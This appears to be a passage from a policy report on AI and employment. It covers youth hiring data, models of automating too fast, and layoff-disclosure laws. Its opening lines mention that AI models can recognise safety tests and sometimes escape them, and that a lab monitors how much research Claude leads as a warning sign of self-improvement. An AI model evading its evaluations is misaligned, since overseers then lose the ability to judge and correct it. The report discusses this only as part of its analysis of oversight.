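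Independent graders would still have to rely on tests that models can recognise and sometimes escape. A staged system also has to approve a model's training before anyone can examine the model, so the approval depends on extrapolating from the previous model. Faster progress makes each extrapolation larger.

### No test for harm to workers

None of these arrangements makes a model's release depend on its effect on jobs. The company frameworks cover catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model that processes insurance claims could pass every test and still replace an insurer's entire claims staff.

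A laboratory test could not predict how many clerks would lose their jobs, because that depends on how the insurer uses the model. But the insurer could track how many claims its system settles without a clerk, and a sharp rise would give the clerks some notice that they were losing their bargaining power. Anthropic already collects a roughly similar figure for one occupation, AI research. It tracks how much of its own research Claude leads, because a rising share is a warning sign of recursive self-improvement.

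## Whether AI is displacing workers, and how fast

Economists who looked for mass job losses from AI had not found them by mid-2026. Several did find that young people are having more trouble getting hired into office jobs that AI can partly do, but they disagree about how much of this AI causes. This matters because the labour case for a halt relies on AI displacing people quickly and in many occupations at once.

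### How economists measure exposure

Official statistics count how many people work as claims clerks, but not how many clerks machines have replaced. Researchers therefore start with an estimate of each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up, and check whether employment has done worse in highly exposed occupations than in others. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes this method.

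*GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, provides a widely used set of scores for how exposed each occupation is to language models. They took the US government's list of tasks for each occupation and asked whether a model could halve the time each task takes without making the result worse. A task counts fully if a model could do this alone, half if it would need extra software, and otherwise not at all. If a model alone could halve the time for four of a claims clerk's ten tasks, and a model with extra software could do so for another four, her exposure is (4 + ½ × 4) / 10, or 0.6.

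Jobs do not disappear in proportion to the tasks machines can do, so AI will not necessarily replace a clerk whose job has a high AI exposure score. Many studies, including the best-known American one, also use scores generated by GPT-4, so they reflect an old model's estimates of what AI can do.

Anthropic publishes a measure based on actual use, which estimates how often people bring each kind of task to Claude and whether they hand the task over or work on it with the model. This is closer to what happens in offices, but it covers only Anthropic's customers.

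### Young Americans in exposed jobs

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and tracks employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026. Employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no sign of widespread displacement.

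Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three, so it was 19% lower in exposed jobs than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in eleven months. If it kept growing at that pace, which is not guaranteed, it would reach 50% in about seven more years. Amodei forecasts a faster decline, with AI eliminating up to half of entry-level office jobs by 2030.

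Employers are mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. At the insurer, this would mean that current clerks keep their jobs while vacancies go unfilled. That is easier on people who already have jobs, but it makes it hard to compensate those who miss out. A 23-year-old whom nobody hired gets no severance pay and often hasn't worked long enough to qualify for unemployment insurance.

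The way people use AI also seems to matter. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but the study found no similar pattern in occupations where people mostly use it as a helper. High interest rates would not obviously produce that difference, so it is some of the study's best evidence that AI is involved.

There is much less evidence of losses among older workers. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed occupations trail those in the least exposed by five to seven percentage points, depending on the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite Hyman and colleagues, who found suggestive evidence in California unemployment claims that layoff rates were higher among exposed workers with degrees.

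### Why the gap is not a count of lost jobs

The 19% figure is a gap between two groups, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed group, so it does not mean that AI has taken a fifth of young people's jobs. Suppose 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in unexposed ones, but ten of the first group take unexposed jobs instead. Exposed employment is then 18% lower than unexposed employment (90 against 110), even though all 200 people have jobs.

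In the ADP sample, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline in more exposed ones. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, while employment in every older age group grew, in one case by 11%. Some of the young workers missing from the sample may have found jobs at start-ups and other firms it doesn't cover.

The comparison can understate the harm as well. If AI reduced hiring equally in every occupation, there would be no gap at all.

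### Interest rates, over-hiring and degrees

Rising interest rates are a leading alternative to AI as an explanation for weaker hiring. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and firms tend to hire less when borrowing costs more. Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, call the AI explanation "flawed". Other proposed explanations are remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners, and the pandemic, which disrupted students' education.

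Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table gives their estimates of how many percentage points lower young workers' employment growth was in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison holds constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
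| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates make little difference to the gap. Construction is very sensitive to them but has little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. The test is not conclusive, because its measure of rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries rather than office work.

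Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. Controlling for it cuts the gap by half or more, and the remaining estimates are too imprecise to rule out a gap of zero at the usual 95% level. But exposure and education are hard to separate, since graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed fifth. Controlling for education may hide part of AI's effect, if AI is good at exactly what colleges teach, and may also remove a rival cause, if recent graduates learned less because of the pandemic.

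Over-hiring explains some of the decline but probably not all of it. Firms expanded office jobs during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed. That gain had disappeared by late 2022. If the decline were only a correction for over-hiring, it should have stopped there, but employment in the most exposed occupations then fell about another 17 points relative to the least exposed. Excluding technology firms, which had hired especially heavily, makes the estimated decline only slightly smaller.

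The dispute over remote work is partly about data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll records and still found a link to AI exposure.

It is also unclear how well ADP's customers represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 in the Census Bureau's large household survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gap is nearly the same in both sources, at more than 20 points. The sources differ mainly in education, health care and public administration. The finding is therefore more reliable for industries such as finance than for the whole economy.

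### Evidence from other countries

France has a milder version of the American pattern. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared occupations by how easily generative AI can perform or assist with their tasks. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen further in the more exposed occupations. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that report using AI intensively has not noticeably diverged from that at other firms.

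An earlier French study, *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (2025) by Philippe Aghion and colleagues, found that firms that adopted AI went on to employ more people and sell more, although the effect was less favourable when they used it for administration. The data cover 2018 to 2020, before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about the effects of today's models.

Comparisons between firms also have a general weakness. An insurer that automates may take customers from one that doesn't. The automating insurer might then hire while its competitor lays people off, and a study of adopters would include only the hiring. Firms that are already growing may also be the most willing to try new technology.

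Who gets hired can also change while total employment grows. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum examined data on 62 million workers at 285,000 firms, and counted a firm as an AI adopter if it advertised jobs for people to integrate AI. AI World reports that junior hiring at these adopters slowed sharply from early 2023, while their senior employment kept growing.

The evidence against AI as the main cause of the fall in youth hiring is stronger in Canada. A Statistics Canada study from November 2026 found little evidence that AI was to blame, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). An earlier paper from the agency, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*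 (2026), found that employment had generally grown since November 2022, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI.

Royer and Tapp (2026), in *The Weakest Link*, attribute more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to weak hiring and very little to people losing or leaving jobs. Teenagers have suffered most, and the Indeed Hiring Lab traces their losses to shops, hotels and restaurants. A chatbot cannot do much of that work. So an ordinary weak economy can also cause a collapse in youth hiring without a wave of layoffs, a pattern that could look like a sign of AI in American data.

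The Bank of Canada finds that unemployed people have had more difficulty getting work in occupations highly exposed to AI, relative to others, since 2019, but that comparison starts three years before ChatGPT was released.

Norway is a useful test because 35% of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest share in Europe. Researchers there compared young people in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after the tools became widely available. Using three methods, they found no evidence that AI had made young workers particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026). In Sweden, researchers found that young people were struggling to get jobs exposed to AI while older workers' employment rose. Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) nevertheless links the overall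 fall in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

Given the differences between countries, access to AI alone is unlikely to reduce young people's employment. AI may do so where firms use it to replace beginners, or where hiring is already weak.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Members of Congress have cited a more direct figure of over 54,000 American layoffs attributed to AI in 2025, from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new work. The firm collects announcements of job cuts and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. AI accounted for less than 5% of the 1.2 million cuts it recorded that year. American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the year's AI total roughly equals one day of layoffs and dismissals.

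These figures depend on what employers choose to say. Amazon blamed AI for 30,000 job cuts, according to The Globe and Mail's *Employment numbers don't yet show a link*. But after the company announced the first 14,000 in October 2025, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the reason was culture, not AI, at least for the moment.

Employers may prefer to attribute layoffs to AI because investors like efficiency more than falling sales. RBC's *Frozen job ladder* raises the possibility that executives are using AI as cover for correcting past over-hiring. A company may also lay off workers to help pay for data centres and cite AI, even though AI has not taken over their work.

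Other employers have good reason not to announce that software has replaced staff, since doing so invites bad publicity and alarms the remaining workers. In March 2025 New York State added a checkbox about automation to the form that large employers must file before mass layoffs. None of the hundreds of employers that filed in the first few months ticked it.

The count also omits jobs that employers never advertised, which account for most of the effect in the payroll studies. This makes it a poor measure of displacement, even if every employer is honest.

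### Why the pattern could change

AI has probably begun to reduce entry-level hiring in some office occupations, though nobody yet knows by how much. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that existing studies cannot determine the total effect, partly because firms' adoption of AI is still modest. These studies are even less useful for predicting what will happen if AI agents become able to do most office work.

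Suppose AI can do nine of a claims clerk's ten tasks. The insurer still needs people for the tenth, and may keep many of its clerks if cheaper claims handling brings in more business. Once AI can do the tenth task too, the insurer may need no clerks. Employment figures from before that point would have been little help in predicting the job losses.

Something similar happened to American bank tellers. Banks began installing cash machines around 1970, but the number of tellers kept growing for decades, partly because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. The number fell by roughly a third after about 2010, as customers started banking on their phones. In 2005, an economist could have cited more than thirty years of data as evidence that automation would not reduce the number of tellers.

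Employers are still at an early stage with AI agents. Only a third of American companies had tried even an exploratory project with them, according to a committee record from France's Assemblée nationale. The record suggests that firms first limit hiring while a technology is immature, and that a second stage could follow if agents work as promised. The Banque de France surveyed about 7,000 French companies in early 2026, and Genre and Parpais report that the companies expected AI to have a moderately negative impact on employment over the next three years.

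Employment may not fall suddenly even if AI agents become very capable. Insurers may take many years to reorganise, customers may insist on a person for disputed claims, and new kinds of work may appear. The data to mid-2026 are compatible with either outcome.

### Measurements that would give early warning

So far, hiring of young people in exposed occupations has changed first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen explain in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that the Stanford team now updates its main results every month on a public Canaries Dashboard. Economists should compare these results with hiring in less exposed jobs, because a fall in both would suggest a general slump, as in Canada.

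A rise in dismissals would be a more serious sign, since it would mean employers were no longer waiting for staff to leave. Unemployment claims are useful for spotting this because states receive them every week. It would also be worrying if the gap spread to workers in their late thirties and forties, whose experience seems to have protected them so far.

Changes in pay could be an early sign that employment will fall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between workers more and less exposed to AI, but their data leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some exposed occupations. Economists would also need to know how long displaced clerks take to find new work and how much less it pays, because these largely determine how much money the clerks lose.

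Displacement by AI would show up first in firms' own records, such as the share of claims that an insurer's software settles without a clerk. Governments rarely collect such figures. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would require large employers to report layoffs and unfilled jobs due to AI, although employers would still decide which of these to attribute to AI.

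Collecting workers' occupations through state unemployment insurance records would be cheaper and would avoid that problem. American employers already report each worker's pay to their state every quarter for this insurance, but most states do not ask for the worker's occupation. If they did, economists could check the ADP results against nearly every job in the country.

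## Whether slowing AI would help displaced workers

If AI spread more slowly, an insurance claims clerk would keep her job for longer but still lose it eventually. The insurer and its customers would also wait longer for cheaper claims handling. The delay is worthwhile only if the extra time improves what happens to the clerk afterwards, or if employers are automating faster than is in their own interest.

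In four recent mathematical models of the economy, firms can automate too fast, for a different reason in each model. These results depend on the models' assumptions. Only one of the models compares slowing a technology's adoption with slowing its invention, and its results support slowing only adoption.

### Clerks who cannot borrow

A clerk who loses her job may need several years to retrain and find another. Her income drops, then partly recovers. She would like to borrow against her future pay, but banks rarely lend to people without a job. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) shows that slow job changes and limited credit together lead firms to automate too fast.

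An insurer compares costs and benefits at different dates by using the market interest rate, *r*. It keeps automating until a little more would bring no further gain:

∫ e^(−*rt*) Δ(*t*) d*t* = 0

Here Δ(*t*) is the output that a little more automation adds at time *t*, minus its cost. The integral sums Δ(*t*) over all future years, giving later years less weight. Δ(*t*) grows over time because automation yields its full gain only after the displaced clerks have moved to work where they produce more.

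The clerk would give later years much less weight than the insurer does. Her weight on a dollar at time *t* is e^(−ρ*t*) *u*′(*c*ₜ)/*u*′(*c*₀), where ρ is her impatience and *u*′(*c*) is how much she values an extra dollar when she has *c* to spend. Suppose she has $25,000 to spend this year and will have $50,000 in three years, and that she values an extra dollar twice as much when she has half as much to spend. Slower automation would give her $10,000 more this year and $12,000 less in three years. At 5% interest, $12,000 in three years is worth about $10,400 today, so an investor would refuse the exchange. The clerk would accept it, because she values the later $12,000 at no more than $6,000 today.

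A tax on automation helps displaced workers by keeping up their wages in the years when they are poorest. Beraja and Zorzi find that such a tax is worthwhile even if the government doesn't want to redistribute income, and that the government should remove it once workers have moved to other jobs.

They also simulated the policy in a model fitted to American wages and employment since 1980. Without a tax, automation takes 16 years to get halfway. The best tax stretches that to 22 years. It starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain as much as if their consumption had risen by 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. Overall, welfare rises by 0.20%.

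That is a modest gain for slowing automation by more than a third, and its size is uncertain. In an early draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) put it at 4%, twenty times as much. But giving workers the same benefit in cash would be expensive. In another draft, Beraja and Zorzi (2023) calculated that wage supplements would have to be worth about $19,000 to the average affected worker, or $1.1 trillion in total. That is about 80 times what Trade Adjustment Assistance would cost over the same period at its 2022 budget.

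The argument for slowing automation to help displaced workers is weaker for AI than for industrial robots. Beraja and Zorzi note that AI that works with language tends to affect better-paid workers, who can borrow more easily. A software engineer with savings can pay for her own retraining, but a claims clerk may not be able to.

In the simulation, new workers can also enter any occupation they like, so slower automation only makes them poorer. In the American payroll data, however, people in their early twenties have had the most trouble. A 23-year-old who can't get a first office job also misses the training that comes with it. If AI is keeping young people out of whole careers, they might gain from a slowdown, contrary to the simulation's result.

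### Firms that lose each other's customers

Displaced clerks also spend less, which reduces sales at other firms. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that this gives firms a reason to automate more than is good for their own profits. An insurer that replaces a clerk keeps the whole saving on her salary but shares the resulting loss of sales with its competitors.

Take their illustrative figures and a clerk who earns $50,000. AI does her job for 30% of her wage, so the insurer saves $35,000 a year. Benefits and new work replace 30% of her lost pay, which leaves her $35,000 poorer. She used to spend half of her income in the sector where she worked, so the sector's sales fall by $17,500. With *s* for the saving, ℓ for the lost sales and *N* for the number of equal-sized firms, the shares of jobs that firms automate are:

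- each firm acting alone: (*s* − ℓ/*N*) / *k*
- all firms acting together: (*s* − ℓ) / *k*

The constant *k* reflects the increasing difficulty of automating each further job. A firm with very many competitors ignores almost all of the lost sales, so it acts on a saving of $35,000. Firms acting together would count the full loss and act on the remaining $17,500. Competitive firms therefore automate twice as many jobs as would be best for them jointly, whatever the value of *k*.

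Setting *k* at $70,000 turns this into percentages. The jointly best share is then 25% for any number of firms.

| Competing firms | Lost sales that each firm counts, per job | Share of jobs automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $17,500 | 25% |
| 2 | $8,750 | 37.5% |
| 10 | $1,750 | 47.5% |
| Very many | Almost none | 50% |

If all the insurers stopped automating at 25%, each would gain about $2,190 a year for every job it originally had. At 50% they would gain nothing, because lost sales and the cost of installing the systems would use up the savings. A promise to hold back would not last even if the insurers knew this, because each one earns more by automating up to 50%, whatever its competitors do.

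A basic income for everyone would not change the insurer's choice about whether to automate, since its customers would receive the income either way. Nor would a tax on profits, because the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. A tax of $17,500 on each automated job would bring competitive firms down to 25%. Better AI makes the problem worse, because each firm automates partly to take customers from the others, and these efforts cancel out when all the firms do it.

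The result depends heavily on how much of her income the clerk spends in her own sector. A clerk would not spend half of her income on insurance. If she spent 5%, the lost sales would be only $1,750 per job and the jointly best share would rise to 47.5%, barely below what competitive firms choose. The example therefore makes sense only if the "sector" is a large part of the economy. But then much of the money that clerks stop spending should reappear elsewhere, as owners spend or invest their profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the gap remains when they account for owners' spending. They leave out central banks, which usually cut interest rates when total spending falls.

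The basic model also counts lower prices as a loss to firms but not as a gain to customers. Firms sell exactly as much after automating as before, so the whole drop in spending takes the form of lower prices, but the calculation includes only firms' profits and workers' pay in dollars. The level of automation that is jointly best for the firms is the one a cartel would choose, and the public might well prefer more. The model is more convincing as an explanation of why firms won't restrain themselves than as an estimate of how much restraint would be right.

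### The queue for retraining

Speed can matter even if the same jobs disappear in the end. In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) assumes that AI will eventually take over 35% of the work in an economy and has already taken over a tenth of that. He compares a slower path, on which AI goes from 10% to 90% of the eventual total in 14.6 years, with a faster one that takes 4.4 years.

Displaced workers have to retrain, and there are only so many teachers and places. In Levy Yeyati's model the number who complete the move to a new job each year is:

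*M* = *Z*(1 − e^(−ρ*U*/*Z*))

Levy Yeyati sets the retraining system's capacity at 2.6% of the workforce a year. When there is no queue, a worker takes nine or ten months to get through, a rate of 1.26 a year. If 1% of the workforce is waiting or retraining, about 1% gets through each year, so people take roughly a year. If 10% is waiting or retraining, only 2.6% gets through each year, and at that rate the process takes nearly four years. The slower path displaces at most 2.6% of the workforce in any year, while the faster path displaces up to almost 9%.

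Some people give up when the wait is long, and retire early or live on a disability benefit. New jobs also pay less for a time if many retrained workers arrive at once, which makes waiting less attractive. On the slower path, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good, compared with 26% on the faster one. Both paths displace 31.5% of the workforce in total, so the slower path permanently removes 2.5% of all workers and the faster one more than 8%.

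The faster path also brings higher productivity sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates how large the eventual gain in productivity must be for this benefit to cover the additional costs:

break-even gain = (extra cost of people leaving + extra cost of time spent waiting) / extra benefit of arriving sooner

Offsetting the two costs requires gains of 8.1% and 3.8% when measured by economic output, or 12.0% together after rounding. The break-even gain is lower when measured by welfare, because people who stop working have time for their families and other things. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58% of the earnings they give up, based on an experiment in which job seekers chose between different hours and wages. Only 42% of the first cost then counts, so the break-even gain is 0.42 × 8.1 + 3.8, or 7.2%.

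He compares these figures with estimates published in 2024 by the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries. The lower estimate of AI's effect over ten years, 4.1%, is below both thresholds. The upper estimate, 9.4%, is high enough to justify the faster path if the measure is welfare, but not if it is output.

But the OECD did not estimate what would happen if AI took over 35% of all work. Firms are unlikely to automate that much unless it saves them a lot of money. If AI cost 30% of the wage, as in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's example, automating the remaining 31.5% of work would save 22% of all wages. Wages are 60% of output in Levy Yeyati's model, so the saving would be about 13% of output before the cost of installing the systems. That would be just enough to justify the faster path by either measure. An economy could automate a third of its work and gain only 4%, but that would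 be a very small gain for so much automation.

The queue also explains why employers would displace workers too fast. At the peak of the slower transition, displacing one more clerk costs society about two and a half years of average earnings. She bears 1.22 years of that cost herself. The other 1.29 years fall on people behind her in the queue, and the insurer doesn't pay for that. If the insurer waited five years, the queue would be shorter and the cost to others would drop to 0.46 years of average earnings.

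However, nobody has measured the capacity of the retraining system. Levy Yeyati assumed a value for it as a scenario, and he fitted the slower path to a survey of displaced American workers, which is the source of the 8%. The break-even gain measured by welfare falls from 7.2% to 3.4% if capacity doubles, and rises to 9.0% if it halves. Doubling the number of training places would therefore weaken the case for slowing AI, by cutting the break-even gain by more than half, and would help workers on either path.

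In the same survey, 18% of displaced workers aged 55 to 67 had left the labour force, compared with 4% of those under 35. The model uses a single average worker, so it probably understates the danger for occupations with many older workers.

### Slower adoption or slower invention

These arguments all support slowing the use of AI at work, whereas a halt to research would slow the development of better AI. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) shows that the two have very different costs.

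In their model, a machine that can do a clerk's job sets a limit on her pay, because no employer will pay her more than the machine costs. With a tax on the machine at rate τ, her wage is:

*w* = (1 + τ) / *A*

The more productive the technology is, the less it costs to have a machine do one person's work. If software can handle one clerk's claims for $40,000 a year, competition pushes the clerk's pay down to $40,000. A 10% tax on the software raises both its cost and the clerk's pay to $44,000. The tax helps most at the start, when few clerks have found other work, and should be phased out as they move to other jobs.

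Lehr and Restrepo applied this to the automation of routine American jobs from the mid-1980s. Only 2.7% of the affected workers moved to unaffected work each year, not counting the replacement of older workers by younger ones. The best tax was 7.5–10% for the first decade, falling to 1% by 2020 under the quickest phase-out. Without a tax, the affected workers lost the equivalent of 1–3% of their welfare. The tax removed that loss and could leave them up to 1% better off than before automation. For competition from Chinese imports, which displaced workers similarly, the best tax was 5–10%.

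Yet they found no gain from slower technical progress in either case, even without a tax. Suppose software runs 1,000 claims desks at $40,000 each, and a 10% tax leads insurers to give 100 of them back to clerks. Society loses a saving of up to $4,000 at each of those desks, or about $200,000 in total. Insurers pay $3.6 million in tax on the other 900 desks, which the government can spend or return to the public.

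Suppose instead that there is no tax, but slower research means the software really does cost $44,000 per desk. Clerks get the same pay and keep the same 100 desks. But the $3.6 million now pays for extra computing and engineers' time, so nobody can hand it back. The total loss is $3.8 million, 19 times the loss under the tax, for the same benefit to the clerks.

The difference is even greater for a small change. A 1% tax would return ten desks to clerks, at a loss of about $2,000. Making the software 1% more expensive to run would waste nearly $400,000. A small tax on a new technology therefore helps displaced workers somewhat at almost no cost to society. Even a slight slowdown in progress has a substantial cost, which may or may not be smaller than the benefit to workers.

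In this model, faster progress is always desirable once the right tax is in place. A government that wanted the effects of slower progress could get them by taxing the use of the technology, and it would also collect revenue.

This is the strongest economic argument against restricting research to protect jobs, but it depends on the government being able to tax technology that replaces workers. A tax collector can count industrial robots but would find it much harder to tell whether an insurer's AI subscription is replacing clerks or helping them. Beraja and Zorzi acknowledge that AI software could be difficult to identify for tax purposes. If no workable tax exists, slowing invention could in theory be better than doing nothing. Lehr and Restrepo's estimates for two past waves of displacement, both of which took decades, contradict this, but they have not made an estimate for AI.

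Their model also includes no harm from technology other than lower wages for some people, so the result does not apply to a halt meant to prevent a catastrophe, or to Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's separate argument for adopting a dangerous technology slowly.

Lehr and Restrepo accept that direct payments to the affected workers would be better than even an ideal automation tax, because the payments would not interfere with production. But governments have trouble finding those workers. Economists who studied competition from China estimated that Trade Adjustment Assistance replaced less than one cent of each dollar of pay that American workers lost.

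Two other groups of economists support taxing robots because of inequality. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning study machines that permanently lower pay at the bottom relative to the top, and their reasoning can justify a lasting tax. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles argue that the tax should last only until the workers who trained for routine jobs have retired. Both proposals tax the use of robots but leave engineers free to invent better ones.

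### If there were few new jobs

In all four models, displaced workers can usually find other work or income. But if AI learned to do nearly all office work, and robots learned to do much of the other work, many people might never find another job.

Beraja and Zorzi's argument for taxing automation depends on displaced workers' incomes recovering. A displaced clerk who expects her pay to recover would borrow until then if she could. If her pay has fallen for good, she has no higher future income to borrow against, so limits on credit no longer matter and the argument fails. A government might still tax automation to help her, but only by making other people worse off.

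If retraining did not lead to jobs, most displaced workers would eventually leave the labour force on both of Levy Yeyati's paths, so the slower path would keep fewer of them in it. Something similar happens in his results when retraining places are very scarce. The break-even gain, measured by welfare, falls from 9.0% to 7.6% because so many people give up even when automation is slow. A slowdown would still give clerks more years of salary, which is worth a lot to a 60-year-old but much less to a 25-year-old.

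Lehr and Restrepo phase out their tax because workers leave the affected jobs. If those workers had nowhere else to go, they would need the tax indefinitely. The paper's comparison between taxing a technology and slowing its invention would still hold, because only the tax would raise money.

Only Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's argument becomes stronger if nothing replaces the clerk's lost pay. The sector would then lose $25,000 in sales for each automated job, and the share of jobs that it would be best for firms as a group to automate would fall from 25% to 14%. But a new job is only one way to replace her pay. If the government replaced all of it, firms would no longer be automating too much, even if she never worked again.

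A shortage of new jobs would therefore leave displaced workers much worse off, but it would add little to the case for delaying AI. It would mainly strengthen the case for giving those workers a permanent share of the income from AI.

### What a halt to research or data centres would change

Companies are already replacing staff with existing AI models, and halting the training of new ones would not stop them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Block, a payments company that cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable, but if these are even partly true, models weaker than today's could already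 replace some workers.

Most employers have barely started using AI agents. Insurers, for example, could spend the ten years after a halt in AI research installing agents that are already for sale, and software companies would keep making those agents cheaper and easier to use.

A lasting halt would, however, limit how much work AI could eventually take over, so a clerk might keep her job if today's models could not do all of it. When Levy Yeyati lowers the eventual share of automated work from 35% to 25%, the productivity gain needed to justify fast adoption drops from 7.2% to 3.8%, because fewer people are in the queue. A research halt can thus protect people whose work AI cannot yet do, but it does least for those whose jobs are in danger now, such as the customer-support workers.

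A moratorium on data centres would instead make computing scarce. If that raised the price of running the claims software from $40,000 to $44,000 per desk, clerks would benefit as much as they would from a 10% tax, but the extra $3.6 million would go to the owners of existing data centres rather than the government. Similarly, a limit on imports raises prices much as a tariff does but can leave the extra money with foreign sellers. Scarce computing would also raise costs for hospitals and laboratories that replace no workers, while a tax on automation could spare them.

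A temporary halt would not have the same effect as slower adoption. If adoption paused for two years and then resumed at its former speed, the queue in Levy Yeyati's model would start two years later but grow just as long, and the same 26% of displaced workers would drop out on the faster path. The pause would help only if someone used it to add training places.

The outcome could be worse if much stronger models came out as soon as the halt ended. Lehr and Restrepo studied a similar case in Colombia, which removed much of its protection against imports within two years, starting in 1990. They estimate that the government should have kept a quarter of the original tariffs until 2000, because only about 3% of the affected workers could move to other work each year. Their formulas also cover changes announced well in advance, which give people time to save and look for other jobs. Workers would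 have no date to plan around if a halt lasted until Congress was satisfied.

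## Rules that protect workers without restricting research

Governments and unions can also protect workers without restricting research, by acting when an employer replaces staff with AI, such as an insurer replacing its clerks. Most of the rules they could use already exist somewhere, so there is some evidence of how well they work.

### Making employers give notice

Since 1989, federal law has required large American employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Notice gives people time to look for work while they still have a salary. Jonas Cederlöf and colleagues found that laid-off workers in Sweden who were entitled to longer notice spent less time out of work and found better-paid jobs.

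Getting employers to say that AI is the reason for layoffs has been harder. More than a year after New York added the automation checkbox to its layoff form, no company had ticked it, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The state had changed the form but not the law, so employers could not tell whether they had to answer, or whether AI had to be the only cause. Employers cite AI more readily in public. In the first eleven months of 2026, employers nationwide attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, which was 21% of all the cuts they announced and about 2.6 times as many as a year earlier, as Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. Insurers were among the employers that cited AI in November.

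California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026. The law covers workplaces with 75 or more employees. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, the employer's notice must list the jobs it is cutting, the tasks that machines will take over and the type of system involved, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish summaries every quarter. The law should take effect on January 1, 2027, because it sets no date, although Giella gives July. Connecticut has had a similar requirement since October.

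An insurer could still avoid the California rule without lying. A mass layoff means 50 or more people within 30 days, so the insurer could dismiss 45 clerks in January and 45 more in March. It could also stop hiring, which seems to account for most of the effect on young workers. Earlier drafts would have made employers tell the state when AI led them to stop hiring for an occupation, and would have given displaced workers the first chance at other jobs in the company. The legislature removed both provisions, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) show, and asked instead for a report on AI and hiring by 2028.

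The Hawley–Warner bill, which would cover unfilled jobs, is still before the Senate's labour committee, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June. Gioino reported that the Senate bill will lapse in January unless someone reintroduces it in the new Congress, where Sanders is due to chair the committee. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counted six bills on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026, mostly about collecting data and supporting training. In August, Steptoe (2026), a law firm that tracks selected AI bills, listed none of them as enacted.

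### Taxing machines more, or people less

The United States taxes labour more heavily than machines. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate the effective tax rate on labour at 25.5–33.5%, and the rate on software and equipment at about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. The rates differ partly because firms can deduct the cost of equipment long before it wears out. In 2025 Congress made permanent a rule that lets firms deduct the full cost immediately.

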